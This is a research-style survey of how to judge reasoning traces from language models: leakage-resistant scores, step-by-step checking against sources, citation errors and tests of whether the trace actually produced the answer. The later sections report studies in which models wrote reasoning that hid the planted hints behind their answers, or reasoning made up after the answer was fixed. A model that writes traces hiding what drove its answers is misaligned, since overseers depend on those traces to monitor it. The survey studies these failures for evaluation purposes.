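Both tests are vulnerable to leakage, where a trace seems to support an answer only because it states or hints at that answer. Suppose the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the explanation is that you can keep them fresh in the refrigerator. An evaluator who cannot see the answer will guess "refrigerator", but the explanation gives no reason for it. Deleting exact statements of the answer doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase may remain.

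A simple way to score a trace is to measure how much it raises an evaluator's probability for the answer:

gain = ln p(*a* | *q*, *S*) − ln p(*a* | *q*)

Suppose an evaluator gives "refuse" a probability of 0.50 from the question alone. After it reads the argument from rules 2 and 3 and the broken seal, the probability rises to 0.90, a gain of ln(0.90/0.50) = 0.59. If the trace instead says only "The customer should not get the money back", with no reasons, the probability rises to 0.99, a larger gain of 0.68.

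Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to fix this by changing the baseline. They first write a "vacuous" sentence *b* that merges the question and the answer, such as "The shop should refuse to refund the software". They then train two models to predict the answer. One, *g*′, reads only *b*, and the other, *g*, reads *b* and the trace:

REV = ln *g*(*a* | *S*, *b*) − ln *g*′(*a* | *b*)

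The score is meant to measure what the trace adds beyond restating the question and the answer. If *g*′ gives the answer a probability of 0.60 and a good trace raises this to 0.90, REV is ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. A trace that only repeats *b* leaves the probability at 0.60 and scores 0. A trace that supports a different answer and lowers the probability to 0.30 scores −0.69.

Chen and colleagues compared REV scores with the judgments of crowdworkers, who said whether an explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added. On 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the workers did, while two older measures based on accuracy did not. Chen and colleagues also used REV to score chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92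 and 0.99. Scores were also similar for right and wrong answers, so a model can evidently write reasoning that leads to its answer even when that answer is wrong.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in REV's baseline. If the only possible answers are yes and no, *b* nearly reveals the answer. If *g*′ then assigns that answer a probability of 0.98, no trace can score above ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02. They also object that REV never gives its models the question by itself. In their experiments, an explanation that only repeated the question got a high score.

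RORA goes back to the question as the baseline and trains the evaluator to ignore leaks, in three stages.

1. A small, crude model learns to guess the answer from the trace alone. Because it is too weak to follow an argument, the words it relies on are probably leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the trace as it was. Some copies now hint at the wrong answer.
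3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty if its predictions work better on some versions than on others. The hints no longer go reliably with the correct answer, so it learns to disregard them.

The RORA score is the gain over the question alone, as measured by this evaluator. The following figures for the refund are invented, and each case starts from 0.50.

| Trace | Ordinary evaluator | Gain | RORA's evaluator | RORA score |
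|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Restated answer | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Argument and restated answer | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. RORA gave human-written explanations a score of 0.115, or 0.119 with the answer appended, and gave a bare statement of the answer 0.038. REV wrongly ranked the bare statement higher, at 0.147 against −0.038 for the human-written explanations. RORA's scores also had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but still too low to trust RORA's score on any single trace.

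Jiang and colleagues also explain why blanking out the leaking words isn't enough. In "the policy does ___ allow a refund", the grammar shows that the missing word is probably "not", and they found in pilot experiments that models could use such clues. Anyone preparing traces for an answer-hidden test would do better to delete or rewrite the whole sentence that leaks the answer.

Neither measure checks whether the explanation is true. Both belong to a wider family of information measures, and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about that family. Across seven datasets, the usable information in explanations rose with their average length, with a correlation of 0.895. But five of the datasets had information scores very close to zero, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two. The datasets also cover different kinds of task, and harder tasks may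 need longer explanations. Still, an evaluator who uses such a score should check that it doesn't just reflect length.

### What quotations change

In grounded reasoning, the quotations supply premises, but the step from the premises to the verdict may stay unstated. Suppose the model in the refund case had written only this before its decision:

> Rule 2 of the policy is "No refunds for opened software." The return record reads "Item: software. The seal was broken."

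Many evaluators would fill in the step about the broken seal and reply "refuse", though a strict evaluator would reply "inconclusive". The free-prose trace, without its last sentence, makes "refuse" easier to infer, so it could do better on the test even though it relies only on what shops usually do.

The free-prose trace has the same gap, but the test can't detect it there. The model inferred from a broken seal that "this buyer opened the software" and presented the inference as a fact. The evaluator must grant the premises, so she never questions it. With quotations, she can see that one document uses "opened" and the other "broken", and ask whether a broken seal is enough to establish that the software was opened. Quotations may therefore make a trace look worse on inferential support simply because they leave the missing step visible.

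If a trace only cites its evidence, as in "see rule 2 and the return record", the evaluator has nothing to reason from without the file. If she gets the whole file, she may decide the case herself, much as the phone evaluator could from its screenshot. A reasonable compromise is to replace each citation with the passage it points to and show her nothing else from the file. For a bounding box, she would see the marked part of the image.

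Quotations also make it harder to define a leak. "No refunds for opened software" strongly suggests a refusal, and a crude model trained on many refund cases might flag the words "no refunds". RORA would then train its evaluator to ignore the rule that decides the case. In another case, the file might contain a supervisor's note saying "Refuse this one", which the model quotes. The quotation is genuine, but it gives the evaluator someone else's decision without the reason for it. Whether to delete such quotations is especially important when comparing grounded traces with free prose, because masking may remove more from the grounded trace.

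## Are the claims in the reasoning backed by the evidence?

An evaluator who sees only the question and the trace cannot tell that the 14-day limit is invented. She has to compare the trace with the shop's file. She could give one verdict on the whole trace, but checking each step separately also shows her where it goes wrong.

### Checking one step at a time

The procedure has five stages.

1. Split the trace into steps, usually one sentence each.
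2. Mark each step as a claim from the source, an inference from earlier steps, or both.
3. Compare each claim with the source.
4. Check whether each inference follows from the question and the earlier steps, taking those steps as true for the moment.
5. Decide how any failed step affects the trace as a whole.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) set out this scheme in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which introduced the REVEAL benchmark. One of their examples shows why stage 4 takes the earlier steps as true. A trace lists the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and ends with the conclusion that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the evaluator should record an incorrect claim and a valid inference.

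Some steps are both a claim and an inference. For example, the model inferred "This buyer opened the software" from the broken seal. The evaluator judges the facts and the inference in such a step separately, assuming each time that the other is right. The trace's claim about what shops usually do fails stage 3, even if it is true, because nothing in the file supports it.

For REVEAL, the team collected 1,002 reasoning traces from three models of the time, including GPT-3, and had five people judge each step. Annotators checked facts and logic in separate tasks because the team thought doing both at once was harder. Checking a fact requires reading one paragraph closely, while checking an inference requires following the whole argument. The models did far better on logic. They got 87.5% of the inferences right, but Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of their factual claims. About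 77% of the traces had at least one claim without full support, while 18.5% had a faulty inference.

However, the models had answered from memory, and the team searched for the Wikipedia paragraphs afterwards, so a claim could lack support because the search had missed the right paragraph. When Jacovi and colleagues looked closely at 40 unsupported claims, 21 turned out to be true. The annotators also found the work difficult, and the team set aside 18% of the traces because fewer than three of the five agreed on some step.

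Automatic evaluators did better when they judged each step separately. GPT-3 scored 35.6 out of 100 when it gave a single verdict on each whole trace, and 71.9 when its verdicts on individual steps were combined. PaLM 2 went from 61.9 to 76.4. These are F1 scores, averaged over correct and incorrect traces, and they are high only if an evaluator catches most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The models are old, but the gain was large for all four tested.

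### How far one bad step spreads

In REVEAL, a trace is correct only if every relevant step is correct. This rule is simple, but it doesn't specify how to treat a step that follows logically from an earlier mistake.

Researchers differ on how to judge steps that build on an earlier error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives them a separate label, "accumulation error". *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for checking mathematical solutions that instructs the evaluator to count any step based on an error as incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about sound recordings, has a less strict rule. If a trace falsely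 reports a dog bark, a later step that merely repeats this can pass, but one that uses the bark to choose an answer fails.

The rule for counting errors can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a model misreads a date in step 2 of a six-step trace, and steps 3, 5 and 6 reason correctly from that date. If the evaluator judges each step on its own, one step in six is bad (17%). If steps that rely on an earlier error also count as bad, four in six are bad (67%). If the evaluator cuts the trace after the first mistake, one of the two remaining steps is bad (50%). Error rates from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule.

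None of these rates shows whether the answer still has support without the bad steps. Suppose the shop's model gives two separate reasons for refusing, the opened box under rule 2 and the invented 14-day limit. REVEAL's rule would fail the trace, but the opened box alone still justifies the refusal. To find such cases, an evaluator can list which earlier steps each step needs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) has a language model do this by asking it for the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify each step. The evaluator can then work backwards from the answer, which has lost its support only if every chain of steps leading to it includes a bad step. Even if the answer is still supported, the manager should want to know that the model made up a rule.

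### Eight kinds of error in traces with citations

GRACE, the benchmark of cited traces by Pham and colleagues, avoids REVEAL's search problem because the models were given the documents. Pham and colleagues prompted the ten models to base every step on the documents, cite them at the end of the step, and add nothing from elsewhere. Steps deduced purely from earlier ones didn't need a citation. The team also removed exam questions that need outside facts, such as those asking what would weaken an argument.

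To find out how steps go wrong, the team had a language model criticize them without giving it a list of error types. It faulted more than 30,000 steps. Software grouped the criticisms by similarity into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged these into eight types. The examples below come from the paper.

| Half of the benchmark | Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | The documents do not support the claim. | No passage says where the director Mario Bava died. The model infers Rome, partly because his film is Italian. |
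| Grounding | Contradiction | The claim conflicts with the documents. | The passage says the French won at Borodino. The model says the Russians did. |
| Grounding | Confusion | The model attaches a fact to the wrong thing. | "Hogeschool" is a term used in Belgium and the Netherlands. The model says Finland uses it too. |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The model says that information is missing when it is there. | The passage says when the Circus Maximus was built. The model says it does not. |
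| Inference | Reversed reasoning | The model turns a condition around. | A group must unite to influence legislation. The model writes that an inability to unite is necessary. |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The model mistakes what the passage claims. | An alliance fought against Napoleon. The model makes him a member of it. |
| Inference | Rule violation | The step breaks a stated constraint. | Berto does not go to Canada. The model sends him there. |
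| Inference | Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises. | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas. The model changes this to "every". |

The types seem fairly robust, since the team found the same eight when it repeated the process with a model from a different developer. Each type's share of the errors is less certain. Reversed reasoning made up 26% of the inference errors according to one model's criticisms and 13% according to the other's.

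For the test set, three LLM judges labelled every step of every trace and were unanimous on 79% of the steps. The team then ranked the traces by how much the judges disagreed and picked from the most disputed ones, while balancing the selection across the ten models. Four trained annotators, working in pairs, labelled the chosen traces, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. The final test set has 437 traces with 2,044 steps.

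The annotators' agreement on whether a step was faithful to the documents had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, calculated as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of steps on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.82 means that they agreed on 91% of the steps. That is high, given that the LLM judges had disagreed on these steps. Kappa was 0.75 for the type of error.

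In the test set, 44% and 49% of reasoning steps were unfaithful in the two sets of multi-hop questions, where the model has to join facts from several Wikipedia passages, compared with 31% and 29% in the two sets of deductive exam questions. Pham and colleagues suggest that each jump between passages is another chance to make a mistake. The multi-hop documents are also longer, with a median of 1,562 words compared with 128 for the exam passages. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

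These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the team chose traces that the judges disagreed about, so at least one judge had usually found something wrong. A random sample would probably contain fewer bad steps. The 49.5% could also be misleading, since the errors that judges dispute may be small and do little harm to the answer. The figures still show that a right answer can easily follow a bad step, and the paper's two case studies show how.

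One question asks for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The model's reasoning places his club, IF Brommapojkarna, in a district of Stockholm, and its answer, Stockholm Arlanda, is correct. The annotators marked the step as unfaithful because the club's location, though true, was not in the passages. Even this label is debatable, because one passage calls another club a "Stockholm rival", which suggests that Brommapojkarna is there too, and the annotators accepted a later step that puts the club in Stockholm.

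In the other case, the model corrects its own mistake. The question states the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then describes a man who told a buyer that a bicycle worked well, though he knew very little about its condition. The model first writes that this fits the principle, then writes that the seller may not have known of the fault, and picks the right option. This trace would fail under REVEAL's rule, even though the answer depends only on the corrected reading.

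### Can software do the checking?

Pham and colleagues gave language models the documents, the question, the trace and the list of error types, and had them label every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at spotting unfaithful steps, with an F1 score of 81.5, followed by GPT-5.4 at 78.5 and Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, at 77.5. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8. Naming the type of error was harder, and Gemini's score fell to 72.1. Without the list of error types, Gemma's score for spotting unfaithful steps dropped to 68.8.

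The test set is deliberately hard, so these evaluators would probably do better on typical traces. But an evaluator that scores about 80 still makes too many mistakes to be reliable on a particular step.

Such verdicts can also be used to train models. The team trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One version based the reward on the final answer, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. The other also rewarded the model for the share of its steps that an automatic checker accepted. With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answers improved, but its share of faithful steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. With the added reward, the share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the corresponding change was small, from 78.3% to 79.1%.

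This improvement may be somewhat overstated. The checker learned from labels that Qwen and Gemma judges agreed on, and judges from the same two families then measured the improvement, so the models may have learned partly to produce what such judges score highly. The improvement in the answers is more reliable because the team scored them against known solutions.

### When a false claim does damage

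GRACE's traces are short and cite their documents. A coding agent, a model that edits software by itself over many steps, writes much longer reasoning and isn't required to cite anything. Its claims can still be checked against the code repository and the task description.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs by four open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models on 100 real software tasks. They focused on what they called "task-grounded reasoning", meaning claims about the task that someone could judge true or false without looking at the agent's own edits. This use of "grounded" is unrelated to anchors. Most of these claims were about how the existing code behaves, what the task requires, or whether a proposed fix would work.

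A language model read the reasoning in all 28,001 steps and extracted 76,537 claims, each with a verbatim quotation that software could verify. People checked 2,149 of the claims and found that 93% were correctly extracted and classified. The same language model then checked the claims against evidence in batches. For each batch, it received a fresh copy of the original code, could run tests and read official documentation, and had to cite the evidence for its verdicts. It did not see the agent's final patch (the set of changes to the code) or the test results, which might have biased it.

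The extracted claims covered only 18.5% of the tokens, but there were about 191 of them per run. The rest of the text was for planning edits, navigating files and tracking progress. The fact-checker refuted 11.2% of the claims, and people confirmed 86% of a sample of these refutations. The team therefore estimates that at least 9.6% of the claims were false. The rate could be higher because the fact-checker may have missed some.

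About 13.5% of the agents' claims about existing code were faulty, compared with 5.5% of their claims about requirements. Only one in every nine confirmed faulty claims referred to something nonexistent or to the wrong thing. Usually the function or file was real but the agent had misunderstood what it did, an error that is harder to notice because looking up the name doesn't reveal it.

Nearly every run contained faulty claims, including 96.7% of the successful ones. Sometimes the agent corrected its mistake. For example, one model assumed that a software library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then revised this after its own check failed. In other cases, the claim was about code that the patch did not depend on. The newer models solved more tasks than their predecessors but also made more faulty claims, mostly because they made about twice as many claims overall. The number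 of faulty claims is therefore a poor predictor of whether a patch works.

But some of the false claims did matter. Of the 188 patches that failed their tests, the researchers traced 127 to at least one faulty claim. In one task, an agent had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users. The agent wrote "Probably exact" about whether the tags were case-sensitive, but the forum software converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag "locked". Claims that led to a failure were only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in failed runs, so they would be hard to find in a list of every false claim.

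To test the link, the team replayed each failed run until just before the agent submitted its patch, then sent a message correcting one of these claims. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays (89%), but only 21 of the replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained or because the fix did not affect the tests. The team concludes that the claims caused the defects. But the message also told the agent what was wrong, which might have prompted the fix even if the original claim had played no part in the defect. A control message that described the defect without mentioning the claim would have helped settle this.

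In the other 61 failed runs, the team found no faulty claim that led directly to a defect. In one, the agent correctly listed a function it needed to move, deleted it from the old file, and never added it to the new one. Checking claims against the source cannot catch this kind of mistake.

### How an anchor can fail

The fact-checker in the coding study had to search the repository for evidence on each claim. Anchoring each claim to its evidence saves much of that search. *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in a trace that come from the question, and people who saw these highlights took nearly 25% less time to judge whether the model's answer was right. But they recognized only about 55% of wrong answers, compared with 84% of right ones. People who see highlights may assume that someone has already done the checking.

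People may also not follow the anchors. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey in which 178 of 203 peer reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that set each of a model's claims beside the evidence for it. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited its text in much the same way.

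How evidence is arranged affects how well people verify claims. In a user study in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people given evidence sentences in ranked order successfully verified 94% of claims and read fewer sentences than people given a selected set, who verified 74%.

An anchor sometimes points to the wrong passage. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations by replacing either the whole case or only the page number. Language models then read the text at the new location and judged whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. With stricter instructions, they caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good citations. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's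 labels on only 84% to 88% of a small sample, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim.

Models that write citations have a similar weakness. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that these models reliably named the right document but struggled to identify the exact passage. A text search would catch an invented quotation, such as the one Verma reproduces from a real court filing. The case exists, but the quoted sentences are not in the opinion.

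An anchor can also lead to the right passage even though the model has misread it. In the Borodino example, the trace accurately quotes the passage as saying that the Russian army had "accepted, and withstood" the battle, so a text search would confirm the quotation. But the model takes these words to mean that the Russians won, although the French won according to the same passage.

Misreadings and inventions seem to be common when models search the web. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ten such models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. An LLM judge labelled 30.6% of the citations as distorting their source. In most of these cases, the page didn't contain the claim at all. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, but its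 labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

Selective citation is harder to detect because every step may be accurate. The refund trace that leaves out the rule on faulty goods is an example. Models seem to tend to leave out disagreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citation sentences in scientific papers with versions filled in by language models. Where the human author had cited a work to disagree with it, the model's version cited it as support in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

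A model may also omit a citation and still answer correctly. *Citation Failure* (2025) separates a wrong answer, which no citation could support, from a right answer with incomplete evidence. If the shop's model answers correctly but cites only rule 2 and not the return record, the manager can repair the trace by adding the missing reference.

Finally, the source may be unreliable, like the stand-in weather tool that returned the same forecast for every city. Seo and colleagues rated 27.1% of the citations as coming from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that chose more suitable sources often represented them less accurately. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources but misrepresented them 42.3% of the time, while a Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources only 12.3% of the time but drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable ones. Seo and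 colleagues rated suitability by type of publication, not accuracy, so even a careful blog post about medicine would count as unsuitable.

Two further problems are only partly about whether the evidence supports the claims. A model may add accurate anchors after its answer is already set, and a long trace about an image may drift from what the image shows.

### Reasoning without a source

Sometimes a trace has no outside source to cite. The problem about the cafeteria's apples contains all the facts a reader needs, and she can check for herself that 23 − 20 = 3, so an anchor would add very little. In mathematics, a trace in free prose can be as checkable as a grounded one if it leaves out no steps.

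Software can do some of this checking. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that translates a trace into a sequence of typed steps, each with a list of the premises it uses. The software runs each calculation and compares the result, and it checks that each deduction fits a pattern from a fixed library. The translation is the weak point of any such system, since a mistake there could hide an error in the original trace or introduce a new one.

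Research-level proofs are harder to check, and they show that mathematics can also depend on sources. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested two ways of checking 21 proofs. A language model that judged each proof as a whole caught the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The errors it missed were false mathematical claims in arguments that otherwise looked rigorous. A stricter method, which checked each step and traced the outside knowledge it relied on, rejected every invalid proof but also failed to verify three valid ones. The sample is too small for the exact numbers to mean much. A proof that relies on a published theorem makes a claim about a source, and a citation would help the reader check it.

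Free prose gives weaker support for an answer when the facts are uncertain and there is no document to consult. REVEAL includes estimation questions such as how much water a school uses in a week. Wikipedia is unlikely to have the answer, and a reader can't derive it from the question. For these questions, the most useful trace states its assumptions separately, such as the number of pupils and the litres each one uses per day. The reader may have no evidence for either number, but she can substitute her own and see how much the answer changes.

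## Did the reasoning produce the answer?

The manager can confirm every citation in the refund trace and still not know whether the model refused because of them. To test for causal support, an evaluator has to run the model again with something changed, such as the trace, the prompt or the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes.

### Five tests

Most of these tests go back to two papers from 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues altered models' traces and recorded how often the answers changed. Turpin and colleagues altered the prompt and checked whether the trace mentioned the change. Later studies also examine activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token.

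The table shows how the main tests apply to the trace "Rule 4 allows refunds only within 14 days. The buyer came back after 20."

| Test | What the evaluator does | Informative result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | Stops the trace after the first sentence and asks for the answer | The model already answers "refuse" | The model may have completed the argument without writing it down |
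| Filler | Replaces the trace with a row of dots | The model still refuses | A different trace might have changed the answer |
| Inserting an error | Changes 20 days to 10 and has the model continue | The model approves the refund | The model may follow text that it would never have written |
| Planting a hint | Adds a supervisor's note, "Refuse this one", to the file | The answer switches to "refuse" and the trace doesn't mention the note | The note may have affected the answer by changing the trace |
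| Reading activations | Trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal state before the trace begins | The prediction is usually right | The model may hold this information without using it |

Cutting the trace short or replacing it with filler shows whether the model needed its reasoning. Inserting an error shows whether the text of the trace can change the answer. Adding a hint to the prompt shows whether the trace omits something that influenced the model, and reading the model's activations shows how early the answer was available. Because these tests measure different things, a model can seem to depend on its trace in one test and not in another.

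### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was in the same position, such as B. The models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning for it that never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

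Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The test has four steps.

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

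Barez and colleagues give the rates as about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also cite work by Chua and Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason may therefore make it mention hints more often. But R1's two results are 20 points apart, so the rate probably depends heavily on which hints researchers use and what they count as a mention.

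A trace can omit a hint and still cause the answer. Suppose the supervisor's note leads the shop's model to invent a 14-day limit, and the model then refuses because of that limit. Editing the limit would change the answer, so the trace causally supports the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model invented the limit. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a trace causal if changing its steps would change the answer, and faithful only if it also accurately includes the other relevant parts of the process. Hint tests check only whether a trace omits influences that a researcher planted.

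### An answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in models' activations before the reasoning began. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, a conclusion followed from its premises, a social interaction was acceptable, or a sentence about sport was plausible.

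For each model and task, the team recorded the activations on 500 questions at the last token before the trace, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction *w* and used this to predict the model's eventual answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgments, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning generally helped most, raising the larger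 Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

An accurate prediction doesn't show that the model had already settled on its answer. The models were usually right, so the classifier may have detected something about the question, such as an implausible detail, that the model would later use in its reasoning. To test whether the direction affected the answer, the team added multiples of *w* to the activations at every token the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and was always more effective than adding a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model that had answered a sports question correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match.

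When the team pushed models towards wrong answers, some traces lacked evidential support because they contained a false premise for the new answer, as in the Messi case. Others lacked inferential support because their premises were all true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Ordinary checks of the text could catch both faults. A third group of traces had both, and this group grew as the push became stronger.

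Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect on the answer may have been direct rather than through the reasoning. They suggest stopping the push before the final answer to separate the two effects. They also tried one reasoning model and had some success in predicting its answer but little in changing it.

The same paper includes two simpler tests, each run on 50 correct answers per model and task. Replacing the trace with dots changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Inserting a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though most of the models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning on that task.

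What an evaluator concludes about a trace therefore depends on what she replaces it with. If the shop's model still refuses when she replaces its reasoning with dots, but approves when she inserts an argument for approval, the model did not need its reasoning to refuse, but different reasoning could still change its answer. An evaluator who reports only one of these results could make the trace look useless or decisive.

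### Deleting one sentence at a time

Replacing a whole trace doesn't show which steps matter. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from traces by 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the answer again. Their measure of necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also showed the models one sentence at a time by itself, and they define sufficiency as the share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer. The two combine into a score called step-level reasoning capacity:

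SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On the GSM8K school word problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for a score of 0.86. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when it judged whether reviews were positive or negative. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps for a review that read "very, very slow", and its verdict stayed negative whichever step the software deleted.

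Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. They call reasoning "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of its steps are necessary, "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy that much but few of its steps are necessary, and "decorative" if it meets neither condition. They found that most general-purpose models wrote decorative reasoning or scaffolding, and that reasoning was most often genuine in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

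However, several steps may give the same reason, so the model could lose any one of them and still reach the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had *k* independent routes to its answer, necessity would be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 or more routes. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. With just two independent routes, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity can be zero.

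Some of the figures are also hard to believe. The review task had only two possible answers, so guessing would recover the right one about half the time, yet o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, got 3% of the reviews right when it had to answer without reasoning, and 0% with each of the three prompts the team tried to rule out a formatting problem. The software may often have failed to get a usable answer from these models. If it counted a missing answer as a changed one, it would also have overstated how many steps were necessary.

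The comparison between kinds of training has its own problems. OpenAI doesn't return o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the deleted sentences presumably came from the visible reply. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty classify that mode as not trained with reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their tests, so Grok-4 can't count as independent evidence for their claim about training.

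A smaller experiment in the paper is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. It used artificial reviews with either a single clue or conflicting clues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". For Claude Opus, 3% of steps were necessary with a single clue and 35% with conflicting clues. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 8% to 28%. When a review contains evidence on both sides, deleting one point can change the answer.

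### Harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, directly tested whether traces matter more on harder questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, and deleted everything after it. They then had the model continue from the corrupted step, because it could have solved the question afresh if they had shown it the trace and asked for the answer in a new turn.

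The table gives the share of cases in which the model's final answer was wrong. Jia and Mu count these as cases where the error reached the answer.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

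Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so inserted errors reached the answer more often where its accuracy was lower. The same was true within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. Errors reached the answer in 7.5% of cases in the high-school psychology subject and 53.7% in global facts.

A difficult task isn't enough for an error in the reasoning to change the answer. The error also has to affect something the model is using. On arithmetic problems with several steps, changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while false statements about the answer did so in only 18.6%. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and less than 1% to the type of error. The gap on the arithmetic problems suggests that the second figure understates how much the type of error can matter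 on a particular task.

The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people labelled a sample of the results. In the randomly chosen part, they found that errors had reached the answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the paper's automatic labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend remains but is less steep.

A further difficulty is that a model that barely got a question right may change its answer after any disturbance to its text. However, Jia and Mu found that continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted error's words than those that silently ignored it, which suggests the models were following the content of the error.

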